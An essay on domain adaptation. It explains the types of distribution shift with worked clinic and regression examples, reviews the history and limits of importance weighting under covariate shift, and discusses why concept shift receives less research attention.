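# Why domain adaptation research centres on covariate shift, and what that leaves out

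## What can change between training data and deployment data?

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that studies models trained on one dataset and used on another. For example, a hospital might train a classifier on its own X-rays and a second hospital might install it, or a company might build a spam filter from last year's mail and run it on this year's. Standard learning theory assumes that both datasets come from the same probability distribution. In *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, Lemberger and Panico (2020) call this an ideal situation that is rarely met in practice.

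Training data come from the source distribution, and the data the model will meet in deployment come from the target distribution. Each example has an input X (the pixels of a scan, the words of an email, a patient's age and symptoms) and a label Y that the model has to predict. Labelled data contain both X and Y, while unlabelled data contain only X. Target data are often unlabelled because labels cost money. To label a scan, for example, someone has to read it and make the diagnosis.

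Most domain adaptation research addresses one kind of difference between source and target data, covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the rule linking inputs to labels does not. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) describes it as probably the most studied kind of shift.

### Two ways to write the same distribution

The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of input and label. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

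P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

The factorisation P(X)P(Y|X) combines how common each input is with how probable each label is given that input. P(Y)P(X|Y) combines how common each label is with how inputs are distributed within each label. Both hold for any data, so using either one requires no assumption. Researchers add an assumption when they suppose that one factor changes while the other stays fixed, and each of the four factors has a type of shift named after it.

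Under **covariate shift**, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a model of home prices is trained mostly on small city flats and is then used in a suburb of large houses, but a home of a given size, age and location still sells for the same price.

In **label shift**, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same, which is covariate shift with X and Y swapped. In the lecture notes *Distribution shift*, Wong (2022) gives the example of a model that predicts COVID test results as the pandemic comes and goes in waves. The share of infected people rises and falls, but infection keeps producing roughly the same signs. Label shift is also called "target shift" or "prior probability shift".

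**Conditional shift** means that P(X|Y) changes while P(Y) stays the same. For example, two post offices may handle the same mix of digits, but the 1s and 7s look different at one of them because it serves a country where people write 1 with a long upstroke and 7 with a bar.

**Concept shift** is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same input calls for a different prediction. In an example from *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018), a model uses flu patients' age, severity of illness and general health to predict whether they will recover or have complications. The medical staff then begin to count further conditions as complications, which changes the correct prediction for some patients even though the patient population is the same. Many definitions add that P(X) must stay constant. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) requires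 only that P(Y|X) differ for some values of the input, and this broader definition is more useful. Concept shift that happens over time is usually called concept drift.

### Why the types overlap

These four categories overlap, so a real change can belong to more than one. Suppose that a symptom appears in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, and that 10% of a clinic's patients are sick. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are sick and 80 of those have the symptom, while 900 are healthy and 180 of those have it. In total, 260 patients have the symptom and 80 of them are sick, so a patient with the symptom has a 31% chance of being sick.

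If an outbreak now raises the share of sick patients to 50%, while the symptom stays as common among the sick and among the healthy as before, the result is pure label shift. Of 1,000 patients, 400 sick ones and 100 healthy ones now have the symptom, so the chance that a patient with the symptom is sick has risen from 31% to 80%. P(Y|X) has changed even though the definition and behaviour of the disease are the same.

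The table compares this outbreak with three other changes that might happen at the same clinic. In the referral case, a specialist unit takes every patient with the symptom and an equal number without it, drawn at random. In the new-strain case, only half of the sick develop the symptom. In the last case, doctors widen the definition of the disease, so half of the patients who have the symptom but used to count as healthy now count as sick.

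| | Source | Outbreak (label shift) | Referral by symptom (covariate shift) | New strain (conditional shift) | Wider definition (concept shift) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the symptom | 26% | 50% | 50% | 23% | 26% |
| Patients who are sick | 10% | 50% | 17% | 10% | 19% |
| Symptom among the sick | 80% | 80% | 92% | 50% | 89% |
| Symptom among the healthy | 20% | 20% | 42% | 20% | 11% |
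| Sick, given the symptom | 31% | 80% | 31% | 22% | 65% |
| Sick, given no symptom | 3% | 20% | 3% | 6% | 3% |

Each change holds one distribution fixed, as defined, but alters most of the others. The referral unit leaves P(Y|X) at its source values of 31% and 3%, but changes both P(Y) and P(X|Y). The outbreak changes P(Y|X) for patients with the symptom more than the redefinition does, even though only the redefinition looks like a change of "concept" in the ordinary sense. A model that had learned the 31% figure would therefore be less accurate for these patients in the outbreak.

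Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models*, state the general point: by Bayes' rule, a change in either P(Y) or P(X|Y) will change both P(X) and P(Y|X). For label shift the size of the effect follows from a short formula, which Lemberger and Panico derive. Writing S for source and T for target,

P_T(y|x) = w(y) P_S(y|x) / Σ w(y′) P_S(y′|x), where w(y) = P_T(y) / P_S(y)

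and the sum runs over all labels y′. In the outbreak the ratio w is 50/10 = 5 for the sick and 50/90, or about 0.56, for the healthy. Five times 31% is about 154%, 0.56 times 69% is about 38%, and 154 out of 192 is 80%. The whole change in P(Y|X) therefore hangs on the new share of sick patients, a single number (which one can sometimes estimate without target labels). No such formula covers the wider definition, because doctors could have redrawn the disease in any way they liked. So although an outbreak and a redefinition both change P(Y|X), and both count as concept shift in the broad sense, they pose very different problems to anyone who wants to repair the model.

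The formula also shows that label shift leaves P(Y|X) unchanged if every input admits only one label, because the source probabilities are then all 0 or 1 and reweighting has no effect on them. Photographs of animals come close to meeting this condition. Wong's notes list a change from equal numbers of dogs and cats to nine dogs for every cat as a "subpopulation shift", under covariate shift. If every photograph clearly shows one animal or the other, P(Y|X) stays fixed even though P(Y) changes, so the example satisfies the definitions of both covariate shift and label shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a camera trained by day and deployed at night as an example of covariate shift. A pedestrian looks different in the dark than at noon, so P(X|Y) changes too. If pedestrians are as frequent as before and every picture is still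 unambiguous, the change is both covariate shift and conditional shift.

Shifts also occur together. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes joint shifts, such as a change in both P(X) and P(Y|X), and warns that a strategy designed for one of the two cannot handle both. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that joint shifts were rarer than other shifts and impossible to solve, whereas Zhang and colleagues write that P(X) and P(Y|X) very often change together, and mention satellite images that differ by season and place. Part of the disagreement comes from how the distribution is factored. The outbreak changes one factor if the distribution is written as P(Y) P(X|Y) and two if it is written as P(X) P(Y|X), and Moreno-Torres and colleagues choose the version that suits the problem. Neither group counts cases, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues give no evidence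 that joint shifts are rare.

### Rival names for the same shifts

Inconsistent terminology makes all of this harder than it needs to be. Moreno-Torres and colleagues gathered the published definitions of covariate shift and found several that require P(Y|X) to stay the same. Under Cieslak and Chawla's definition, however, covariate shift occurs exactly when P(Y|X) differs. Another article gave two definitions that were not equivalent. Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed calling any difference between the joint distributions "dataset shift" and formally defined each type. This has had limited success. Wong's 2022 notes, for example, describe covariate shift as a change in the features while the distribution of labels stays the same, which fixes P(Y), whereas the usual definition fixes P(Y|X).

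"Conditional shift" is the most ambiguous term, because P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) are both conditional distributions. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) used it for a change in P(X|Y), subject to certain constraints, with P(Y) fixed. *Causal Generative Domain Adaptation Networks* (2018) and Zhang and colleagues follow that usage. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, treats "conditional shift" as another name for concept shift, a change in P(Y|X), and *Explaining Concept Shift* uses "conditional distribution shift" in the same sense. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) introduces "conditional probability shift" with a third meaning, in which the probability of the disease at each age may change but the intensity of symptoms, given age and disease, must stay the same.

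"Concept shift" is also used inconsistently, though less so. Moreno-Torres and colleagues define it according to the direction of cause and effect. Where the inputs determine the label, as when a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, concept shift is a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) fixed. Where the label produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms, it is a change in P(X|Y) with P(Y) fixed. They would therefore call the new strain in the table concept shift, while Zhang and colleagues would call it conditional shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) uses the term when both conditional distributions change, and gives the clear example of moving the threshold above which a continuous measurement counts as positive.

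Even with agreed definitions, the type of shift can depend on which variable the model has to predict. Wong lists regional words such as "soda" and "pop" under covariate shift, while the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates concept shift with a map of American names for soft drinks. Both are right, because the regional word is part of the input when a model judges the sentiment of a text and is the output when a model has to name the drink.

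From here on, conditional shift means a change in P(X|Y) with P(Y) fixed, and concept shift means a change in P(Y|X). When label shift or conditional shift causes the change in P(Y|X), we use that narrower name instead of concept shift.

### How the shifts arise

Definitions by factor describe the result of a change but not its cause. In the opening chapter of Quiñonero-Candela's *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), the first collection of papers on the subject, Amos Storkey lists six kinds of shift, most of them defined by cause. Simple covariate shift and prior probability shift are the covariate and label shift defined above. Sample selection bias arises when some process includes certain cases in the training set and excludes others. With imbalanced data, the researcher creates the shift on purpose, for example by collecting as many fraudulent transactions as honest ones because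 fraudulent ones are rare. Domain shift is a change in how people measure or describe the same things, such as a new camera angle or a new unit of currency. Source component shift occurs when the data come from several underlying groups and the proportions of the groups change.

These entries do not correspond one to one with the four types of shift, as selection bias shows. Suppose the probability that a clinic's records enter the training set depends only on the patient's symptoms. Sick and healthy patients with the same symptoms are then equally likely to be included, so P(Y|X) stays the same and only P(X) can change. If inclusion depends only on the diagnosis, P(X|Y) stays the same by the same reasoning, and the result is label shift. If it depends on both, Moreno-Torres and colleagues conclude that selection can produce covariate shift, label shift, concept shift or several of them together.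 They therefore treat selection bias as a cause of shift rather than a type.

The way data are collected can produce covariate shift even when the label causes the inputs. Moreno-Torres and colleagues say that covariate shift occurs only where the inputs determine the label, which would exclude diagnosis from symptoms. Zhang and colleagues give a counterexample in which disease causes symptoms, but patients go to one clinic or another according to how severe their symptoms are. P(X) then differs between clinics, while P(Y|X) stays the same. The referral unit in the table works in the same way. The counterexample seems decisive to me, because it requires only that admission depend on symptoms alone.

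[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "The counterexample is sound, and all it needs is that admission depend on nothing except the symptoms."]

In medical imaging, the term "covariate shift" can cover different kinds of change. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) both count a new scanner and a different patient population as sources of covariate shift. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) separates the two by adding a third variable between disease and image, the patient's true anatomy, which is not directly observed. An older population changes which anatomies are imaged (population shift), whereas a new scanner changes how a given anatomy appears in the image (acquisition shift). After a change of scanner, a pattern of pixels that used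 to indicate a tumour may no longer do so, in which case P(Y|X) has changed.

### What data the learner has

How much anyone can do about a shift depends on what they have seen of the target, and the field classifies its problems on that basis. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the learner has labelled source data and unlabelled target data. For example, the second hospital shares its scans but not the diagnoses. In the table's clinic example, unlabelled data would reveal only the top row, which is 50% for both the outbreak and the referral unit, so the learner could not tell the two apart.

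In supervised or semi-supervised domain adaptation, the learner also has a few labelled target examples, here diagnosed cases from the second hospital. These cases give direct evidence about P(Y|X) in the target, though *Explaining Concept Shift* points out that fitting the new relation separately may be especially difficult with limited target data. Domain generalisation allows no target data. The learner typically has labelled data from several hospitals and must produce a model for one it has never seen, so it can only look for relations that hold across all the hospitals in its data, and these may not hold in the new one.

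*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* states that adapting to concept shift is impossible without labelled target data, because estimating a conditional distribution requires observing both variables together. This is true for a change like the wider definition, which could have taken any form, but not for every change in P(Y|X). In the outbreak, we can adapt without target labels if we assume that P(X|Y) has stayed fixed.

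## How did covariate shift become the default?

When P(Y|X) stays fixed, the learner can adapt without target labels by weighting more heavily the source examples that most resemble target data. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers developed this method in the 2000s. By the end of the decade covariate shift had a name, a proof that weighting gives the right answer in large samples, and several algorithms for computing the weights, and this head start explains much of its later dominance.

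### The easy part of selection bias

Economists studied a broader problem first. In 1979 James Heckman published an article on sample selection bias, for which wages are the usual example. A survey can record wages only for people who have jobs, and people who would earn little are more likely to stay out of work. So among people with the same schooling, those with jobs tend to have higher earning potential. If X is schooling and Y is the wage a person could earn, P(Y|X) differs between the sample and the population, which covariate shift rules out. *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) says that selection bias in economics "may also include a form of the covariate shift".

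The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira isolated the easier case, in which only the inputs differ, and coined the term "covariate shift" for the title of *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). He looked back on that paper in the closing chapter of Quiñonero-Candela's 2009 collection, where several contributors give their personal views. His account suggests that the case attracted him because it could be solved, and that the applications came later. He writes that covariate shift is only a special form of selection bias, and that its simple structure made it easy to solve. He adds that selection bias without a specific structure is difficult, and that statisticians may have to give up unbiased estimation altogether. The theory of covariate shift excited him, but he later moved to another subject, partly because he had no good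 application for it.

### Where the weights come from

Suppose we want the model h with the lowest expected loss on the target, where the loss ℓ(h(x), y) measures how far the prediction h(x) is from the label y. This expected loss is the target risk. Labelled examples come only from the source, so the target risk has to be rewritten as an average over the source. Jiang (2008), in *A Literature Survey on Domain Adaptation of Statistical Classifiers*, does this by multiplying and dividing by the source probability:

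R_T(h) = Σ P_T(x,y) ℓ(h(x), y) = Σ P_S(x,y) · [P_T(x,y) / P_S(x,y)] · ℓ(h(x), y)

The sums run over all combinations of input and label. The right-hand side is an average over the source in which each example counts in proportion to the ratio in brackets. So far the derivation allows any kind of shift, provided that every combination found in the target also has some probability in the source. The trouble is that the ratio involves the joint distribution of the target, which nobody can estimate directly without target labels. It splits into two factors:

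P_T(x,y) / P_S(x,y) = [P_T(x) / P_S(x)] · [P_T(y|x) / P_S(y|x)]

If P(Y|X) is the same in source and target, the second factor equals 1 everywhere and drops out. If P(Y|X) differs anywhere, the factor stays. Under covariate shift, and only then, the correct weight for an example is therefore the importance weight

w(x) = P_T(x) / P_S(x)

and the learner trains by minimising the sum of w(x) ℓ(h(x), y) over the source examples.

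The clinic from the previous section shows why the second factor matters. In both the outbreak and the referral unit, the share of patients with the symptom rises from 26% to 50%, so the importance weight for those patients is 50/26, or about 1.9. This weight is right at the referral unit. In the outbreak, the full ratio is 5 for a sick patient with the symptom and 0.56 for a healthy patient with it, so no single weight for the symptom can equal both. When doctors widen the definition of the disease, the symptom is as common as before, so every importance weight is 1 and weighted training is the same as ordinary training.

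The main attraction of w(x) is that it contains no labels. The second hospital has to share its scans, but nobody has to diagnose them. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, do not use even the source labels to estimate the ratio, because those labels are irrelevant to it. Jiang shows that label shift allows a similar simplification, reducing the joint ratio to P_T(y)/P_S(y). But that ratio depends on how common each class is in the target, which the learner does not observe. Some researchers assumed they knew the class proportions, while others estimated them indirectly. Under covariate shift, the learner has samples from both distributions it needs to compare.

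### Why a fixed rule still needs correcting

Jiang asks why a classifier trained on the source would do badly on the target under covariate shift, since it is supposed to learn P(Y|X), which has not changed. Shimodaira's answer was that this happens when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the true relation between X and Y. Training makes such a model most accurate where the source data are dense, and the dense regions differ between source and target.

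A small example makes this exact. Let the true relation be y = x², and let the model be a straight line through the origin, y = θx. The input x is either 1 or 2. In the source it is 1 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, and in the target these probabilities are reversed. The least-squares value of θ is the average of xy divided by the average of x²:

source: θ = (0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 8) / (0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 4) = 1.7 / 1.3 ≈ 1.31

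target: θ = (0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 8) / (0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 4) = 7.3 / 3.7 ≈ 1.97

The source line is close at x = 1, where it predicts 1.31 instead of 1, but far off at x = 2, where it predicts 2.62 instead of 4. Its mean squared error is 0.28 on the source and 1.73 on the target. The importance weights are 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 for x = 1 and 0.9/0.1 = 9 for x = 2. Multiplying the source probabilities by these weights gives the target probabilities, so the weighted fit gives θ = 1.97 and the target error falls to 0.10.

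Adding a quadratic term makes the model y = θx + φx². The values θ = 0 and φ = 1 fit both points exactly, and training finds them with or without weights. The weights therefore have no error to correct, even though the input distribution has shifted as much as before.

Weighting can make the estimate of θ noisier. In a source sample of 100, about ten examples have x = 2, and those ten get 90% of the total weight, so any noise in their labels strongly affects the estimate. As a compromise, Sugiyama and colleagues' 2007 paper describes raising each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. In the example, λ = 0.5 turns the weights into 1/3 and 3 and gives θ = 1.8, which is closer to the source value but relies less on a few examples. Shimodaira had already addressed this choice. His paper focused on an information criterion (a score for comparing fitted models) for deciding how far to alter the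 weights, and he says importance weighting was not its main contribution.

Weighting also has a limit that no choice of λ removes. Jiang notes that the weighted fit is guaranteed to converge to the best model for the target only if the support of the target lies inside the support of the source. If the target contained x = 3 and the source never did, the weight there would be infinite, and there would be no source example to apply it to. In *Lecture 3*, the covariate-shift part of a short course on transfer learning, Feng and Tian (2024) call an infinite ratio "not fixable in general".

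### Computing the weights from unlabelled data

The weights 1/9 and 9 came from known probabilities. With real data, the learner has only two samples of inputs. The direct approach is to estimate each density and divide one by the other. This works badly when the inputs have many variables, because the densities are hard to estimate and, as Feng and Tian point out, dividing by an estimated density can inflate the errors in the numerator. Several groups therefore looked for ways to estimate the ratio without estimating the densities.

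One solution makes the ratio a classification problem. Jiang credits it to Bianca Zadrozny, who had studied selection bias in classifiers in 2004, and to Bickel and Scheffer (2007). The learner pools the source and target inputs, forgets their labels, and trains a classifier to predict which sample each input came from. By Bayes' rule,

w(x) = (n_S / n_T) · P(target | x) / P(source | x)

where n_S and n_T are the sizes of the two samples. With 100 inputs from each side in the example, there are 100 cases of x = 2, of which 90 come from the target. The odds are 90 to 10, and the weight is 9. Any classifier that outputs reliable probabilities will do, which meant that researchers could use familiar software for a task that had seemed to require new statistics.

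Huang and colleagues proposed kernel mean matching in 2006. This method chooses weights for the source sample so that its weighted averages match the averages over the target sample. In the example, the weights must average 1, so 0.9w₁ + 0.1w₂ = 1, and the weighted mean of x must equal the target mean of 1.9, so 0.9w₁ + 0.2w₂ = 1.9. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives w₂ = 9, so w₁ = 1/9. With more than two input values, the mean alone does not determine the weights. Kernel mean matching therefore compares the averages of a very large set of functions of x, defined by a kernel. With a kernel such as the Gaussian, two distributions have the same averages for all of these functions only if they are identical.

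However, that property holds for the true averages, and a learner has only estimates from finite samples. In the 2009 collection, the learning theorist Shai Ben-David dismisses kernels with this property as irrelevant to realistic learning tasks, because no bound exists on how much relevant information the approximation loses. The criticism seems too strong as a verdict on the method, which can produce useful weights without identifying the distributions perfectly. But it means the property is a poor reason to trust a particular set of weights.

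Kernel mean matching also left a practical difficulty, since its results depend on the width of the kernel and the method included no reliable way to choose it. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, solved this with a procedure they call KLIEP. They model w(x) as a sum of Gaussian bumps centred on target inputs and choose the heights of the bumps to

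maximise Σ log w(x) over the target inputs, with w(x) ≥ 0 and an average of 1 over the source inputs.

This makes w(x)P_S(x) as close as possible to P_T(x) in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Because the objective is an average over target inputs, the researcher can hold some of them out and pick the kernel width that scores best on those. In the example, the solution is again 1/9 and 9.

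They compared the methods on nine regression and classification datasets, with 100 labelled source examples and 500 target inputs in each trial. Errors were scaled so that unweighted training scored 1. KLIEP reduced the error slightly, to an average of 0.94, with results on single datasets ranging from 0.86 to 0.99. Estimating the two densities separately averaged 1.07, worse than using no weights. Kernel mean matching averaged between 0.98 and 1.20 depending on the kernel width, so it could also do worse than unweighted training.

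How they produced the shift matters as much as the scores. For each trial, they picked one input variable at random and admitted examples to the target set with a probability that rose with that variable. The selection did not depend on the labels, so P(Y|X) was the same in source and target by construction. The experiment therefore measures how much weighting helps when the covariate shift assumption holds. No experiment built this way could show the assumption failing, however many datasets it used.

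### Choosing a model without target labels

Practitioners use labelled data not only to train models but also to choose between them, usually by cross-validation. They hold out part of the data, train on the rest, measure the error on the held-out part, and repeat with other parts. Under covariate shift, this measures the error on the source, so it may favour the wrong model for the target.

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller's remedy was to multiply each held-out error by w(x). They prove that, when one example is held out at a time and the weights are known, the expected score equals the expected target error of a model trained on one example fewer. The proof assumes that P(y|x) does not change, which lets them replace a weighted average over source examples with an average over the target. It places no restriction on the loss or type of model, so it covers neural networks as well as linear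 models.

In a simulation, they fitted straight lines to a curve, with source inputs centred on 1 and target inputs on 2, and used cross-validation to choose λ. Over 1,000 runs, the mean test error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with the weighted version. Choosing λ using the test error itself gave 0.069. The gain from weighting the cross-validation was far larger than in the benchmark comparison, but the simulation is a severe case, because a straight line has to extrapolate a curve into a region where source data are scarce. The same paper applies the method to brain-computer interfaces, which translate brain signals into commands. These signals change between the training session and later use, which gave covariate shift the sort of application that Shimodaira had lacked.

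### A book about dataset shift, mostly on covariate shift

In 2006 Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and two colleagues organised a workshop at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, called "Learning When Test and Training Inputs Have Different Distributions". The title mentions only inputs. The 2009 book that grew out of the workshop has a broader title, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. Its preface introduces covariate shift as a simpler case of dataset shift, and Storkey's chapter and some of the theoretical chapters go beyond it. But the part on algorithms consists of five chapters under the heading "Algorithms for Covariate Shift", and the book has no corresponding part for any other shift.

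One of those five chapters hardly fits the heading. Amir Globerson and colleagues study an adversary who deletes features from the inputs, such as a spammer who drops telltale words, and present this as a view of covariate shift. Suppose every spam message in the training data contains the word "prize" and no legitimate message does. If spammers stop using the word, some messages without it will be spam in the target, though none were in the source, so P(Y|X) has changed. The chapter's method does not use importance weights and may work well against such an adversary, but calling the problem covariate shift made the category look broader than its definition.

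### Is the correction needed at all?

Storkey makes the sharpest objection to the programme in the opening chapter of the same book. He considers a model that predicts a person's risk of lung cancer from their smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke, but the risk for someone with given habits stays the same, and so should the prediction. Covariate shift therefore makes no difference to a model that captures the true P(Y|X). Storkey accepts that weighting improves results in the published experiments, but he argues that the benefit is computational, because fitting a simple model with one set of weights for the source and another for the target in effect uses a different model for each.

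The straight lines in the earlier example illustrate his point. The slopes 1.31 and 1.97 roughly summarise x² near x = 1 and x = 2 respectively, and neither line describes the relation better than the other. A researcher who can include the quadratic term gets the right answer in both places and can ignore the shift. Weighting instead lets a simpler model be accurate where accuracy matters, which Storkey grants may be worthwhile when computing resources are fixed.

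Defenders of weighting reply that real models are always misspecified to some degree. Shimodaira gives the example of molecular evolution, the field he had moved on to, where researchers keep improving their models but the models are still "always misspecified considerably" because DNA data accumulate faster. He adds that practitioners often want parameters they can interpret, which favours simple models. Sugiyama and colleagues focus on model selection. A very flexible model has high variance when data are limited, so researchers have to search for one with the right amount of flexibility, and ordinary cross-validation gives biased scores during this search. Even a researcher who ends up with a correct model needs the weights to find it, because the search includes models that are wrong.

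That argument is good for small samples, but it does not show that weighting brings large gains in practice. Arthur Gretton, one of the inventors of kernel mean matching, reports that when his group had plenty of data and cross-validated carefully, weighting made a fairly small difference and did not always help. He expects larger benefits when researchers deliberately choose a simpler model than cross-validation would select, as they often do in brain imaging. This seems the most reliable estimate of the method's value in the book, because Gretton had good reason to promote it.

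Later theory has supported Storkey on correctly specified models. Feng and Tian present a 2024 theorem by Ge and colleagues, who study ordinary maximum likelihood, the unweighted fit that makes the observed source labels most probable. Under certain conditions its excess risk on the target, meaning the risk above that of the true parameters, is at most of the order of

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

where n is the number of source examples, Tr is the trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries), and I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how precisely an example from source or target determines the parameters. Suppose that the true relation in the earlier example were y = 2x plus noise of constant size, so that the model y = θx is correct. The information is then proportional to the average of x², which is 1.3 in the source and 3.7 in the target. The trace is 3.7/1.3, or about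 2.8, whereas it would be 1 for training on target data. The learner therefore needs nearly three times as many source examples as target examples for the same guarantee, but it converges on the right θ without any weights. Using the weights 1/9 and 9 here would roughly triple the variance of the estimate and correct no bias.

Feng and Tian describe similar results for kernel ridge regression, a much more flexible method, when it can represent the true function. A large neural network that fits every source example with zero loss also has zero weighted loss for any positive weights, so the weighted objective cannot distinguish between networks that fit the source perfectly. The weights may still affect which of these networks training reaches, and they matter if training stops before the fit is perfect. Sugiyama's argument still applies to choosing between trained networks, because ordinary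 held-out source data still measure source error.

Storkey and Ben-David also question what the assumption gives a learner who has no target labels. Ben-David calls covariate shift "practically vacuous" unless the learner also restricts the possible labelling functions. In his example, every training example has the label 1 and every test example has the label 0. This can satisfy the covariate shift assumption, because a single rule could assign 1 to all the source inputs and 0 to all the target inputs, but the source labels are useless for predicting the target labels. Storkey writes that only "the most foolhardy practitioner" would use the predictions of a method that relies on the assumption without checking them in the target domain. If he is right, some target labels will be needed at some stage, which weakens the main argument for importance weighting, that it doesn't require them.

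### What the first survey left over

Jiang's survey, last modified in March 2008, shows how the subject looked while the book was in preparation. Domain adaptation had only recently begun to attract much attention under that name, and Jiang set out to organise the existing methods. The chapter on instance weighting starts from the full joint ratio, then groups the methods by the assumption that simplifies this ratio. It covers class imbalance (label shift) first, then covariate shift, with Shimodaira's result and four ways of estimating the ratio.

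The third heading, "Change of functional relations", covers whatever the first two assumptions exclude. It has two short paragraphs. In the first, Jiang points out that P(X|Y) or P(Y|X) may differ between the domains. The second describes a single method, a heuristic by Jiang and Zhai (2007) that removes "misleading" source examples, whose labels would be much less or much more probable for the same input in the target domain. Finding these examples requires some labelled target data, so Jiang concludes that the method suits only supervised domain adaptation.

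## Is concept shift unstudied, or studied under other names?

Jiang's 2008 survey gave two short paragraphs to changes in the relation between X and Y. In *Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Liu, Yoo and colleagues (2022) found a similar imbalance among deep learning methods. They write that most methods deal with covariate shift and that "numerous works" address either it or conditional shift, but that label and concept shift "have not been investigated extensively". This is a fair description of unsupervised domain adaptation, at least for concept shift, but not of machine learning as a whole, because several other fields study changes in P(Y|X), usually with labels from the target domain.

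### What surveys report

Liu and colleagues concentrate on covariate shift because researchers study it most. Their example of concept shift is a tomato, which one country classes as a vegetable and another as a fruit. They consider such cases uncommon in popular object classification and image segmentation tasks. That is reasonable for street scenes, where a car has the same label in both domains, but it is little guide to fraud or medicine, where people revise what counts as a positive case.

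Later publications mostly agree that covariate shift gets the most emphasis. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) says that domain adaptation methods "often focus on covariate shift". *A Systematic Review of Generalization Research in Medical Image Classification* (2024) finds the same emphasis in earlier surveys, none of which, it says, had reviewed solutions by type of shift. However, *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) names both covariate shift and concept shift as the subtypes that have received particular attention. It disagrees with the other two less than it seems to, because it describes research on distribution shift in general rather than domain adaptation.

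Some of the attention to "concept shift" goes to new classes rather than to changes in how familiar inputs are labelled. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) divides all distribution shift into covariate shift and "concept/semantic" shift. It defines the second as a change in P(Y|X), but the cases it describes are mainly new classes, such as a fox shown to a classifier that knows only dogs and cats. If the source contains no foxes, it has no P(Y|X) for a picture of a fox that could change in the target. Recognising an unfamiliar animal is also a different task from learning that doctors now give familiar symptoms another diagnosis.

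There appears to be no published count of domain adaptation papers by type of shift, so "most" and "rarely" in these surveys are the judgements of people who know the literature. *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to a count, but it covers only clinical studies that tried to keep a model accurate as data changed over time. It included 15 of 4,457 candidate publications. Eight of these reported a change in how common the outcome was, three a change in the mix of patients, and two a change in the association between predictors and outcome. Two mentioned a new record-keeping system, and five gave no cause (a study could report several).

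Changes in the patient mix, the closest match to covariate shift, were therefore much less common in the review than changes in the outcome rate. Fifteen studies are too few to establish the proportions for a whole field, and the categories record what researchers believed had changed. But outcomes become known in the ordinary course of care, and in 12 of the 15 studies researchers refitted the model on newer data. Refitting uses the new outcomes directly, so researchers don't have to decide first which factor of the distribution has changed.

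### A case that the standard taxonomy leaves out

Definitions explain part of the imbalance. *A Survey on Transfer Learning* (Pan and Yang, 2010) defines a domain as a set of possible inputs together with P(X), and a task as a set of possible labels together with P(Y|X). Transfer learning means using knowledge from a source domain and task to improve prediction in a target whose domain, task or both are different. The survey distinguishes three settings, based partly on what changes and partly on whether the source and target data have labels.

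| Setting | Task in source and target | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive transfer | Different | Some in the target, sometimes also in the source |
| Transductive transfer | Same | In the source only |
| Unsupervised transfer | Different | None |

Pan and Yang place domain adaptation and covariate shift under transductive transfer, where the source and target tasks are the same. Their definition of a task includes P(Y|X), so a problem in which P(Y|X) changes is not domain adaptation. Researchers who follow these definitions can leave out concept shift without arguing that it is rare. *Adaptive Domain Generalization for Digital Pathology Images* (2023), for example, states in three sentences that concept shift requires labelled target data, that transfer learning can deal with it, and that the project will not focus on it.

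The table has no row for a changed task with labels only in the source. A hospital faces this case when it installs another hospital's classifier, defines the disease differently, and has no diagnoses of its own to check the classifier against. Inductive transfer would require some diagnoses from the new hospital, and transductive transfer would require both hospitals to define the disease the same way.

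On a strict reading, the taxonomy also excludes label shift from domain adaptation. Pan and Yang give two document collections with very unbalanced classes as one example of a changed task. The outbreak at the clinic would also count as a new task, because it changed P(Y|X).

Researchers were already using a simpler version of the division in 2007, in which P(X) changes in domain adaptation and P(Y|X) changes in transfer learning. On this view, transfer learning always needs target labels, because the labelling rule could have changed in any way. But if the new rule were unrelated to the old one, the source labels would be useless, and the source would provide only unlabelled inputs. Transfer learning papers report that source labels help, so their tasks must be related, and a theory of transfer needs an account of how they are related.

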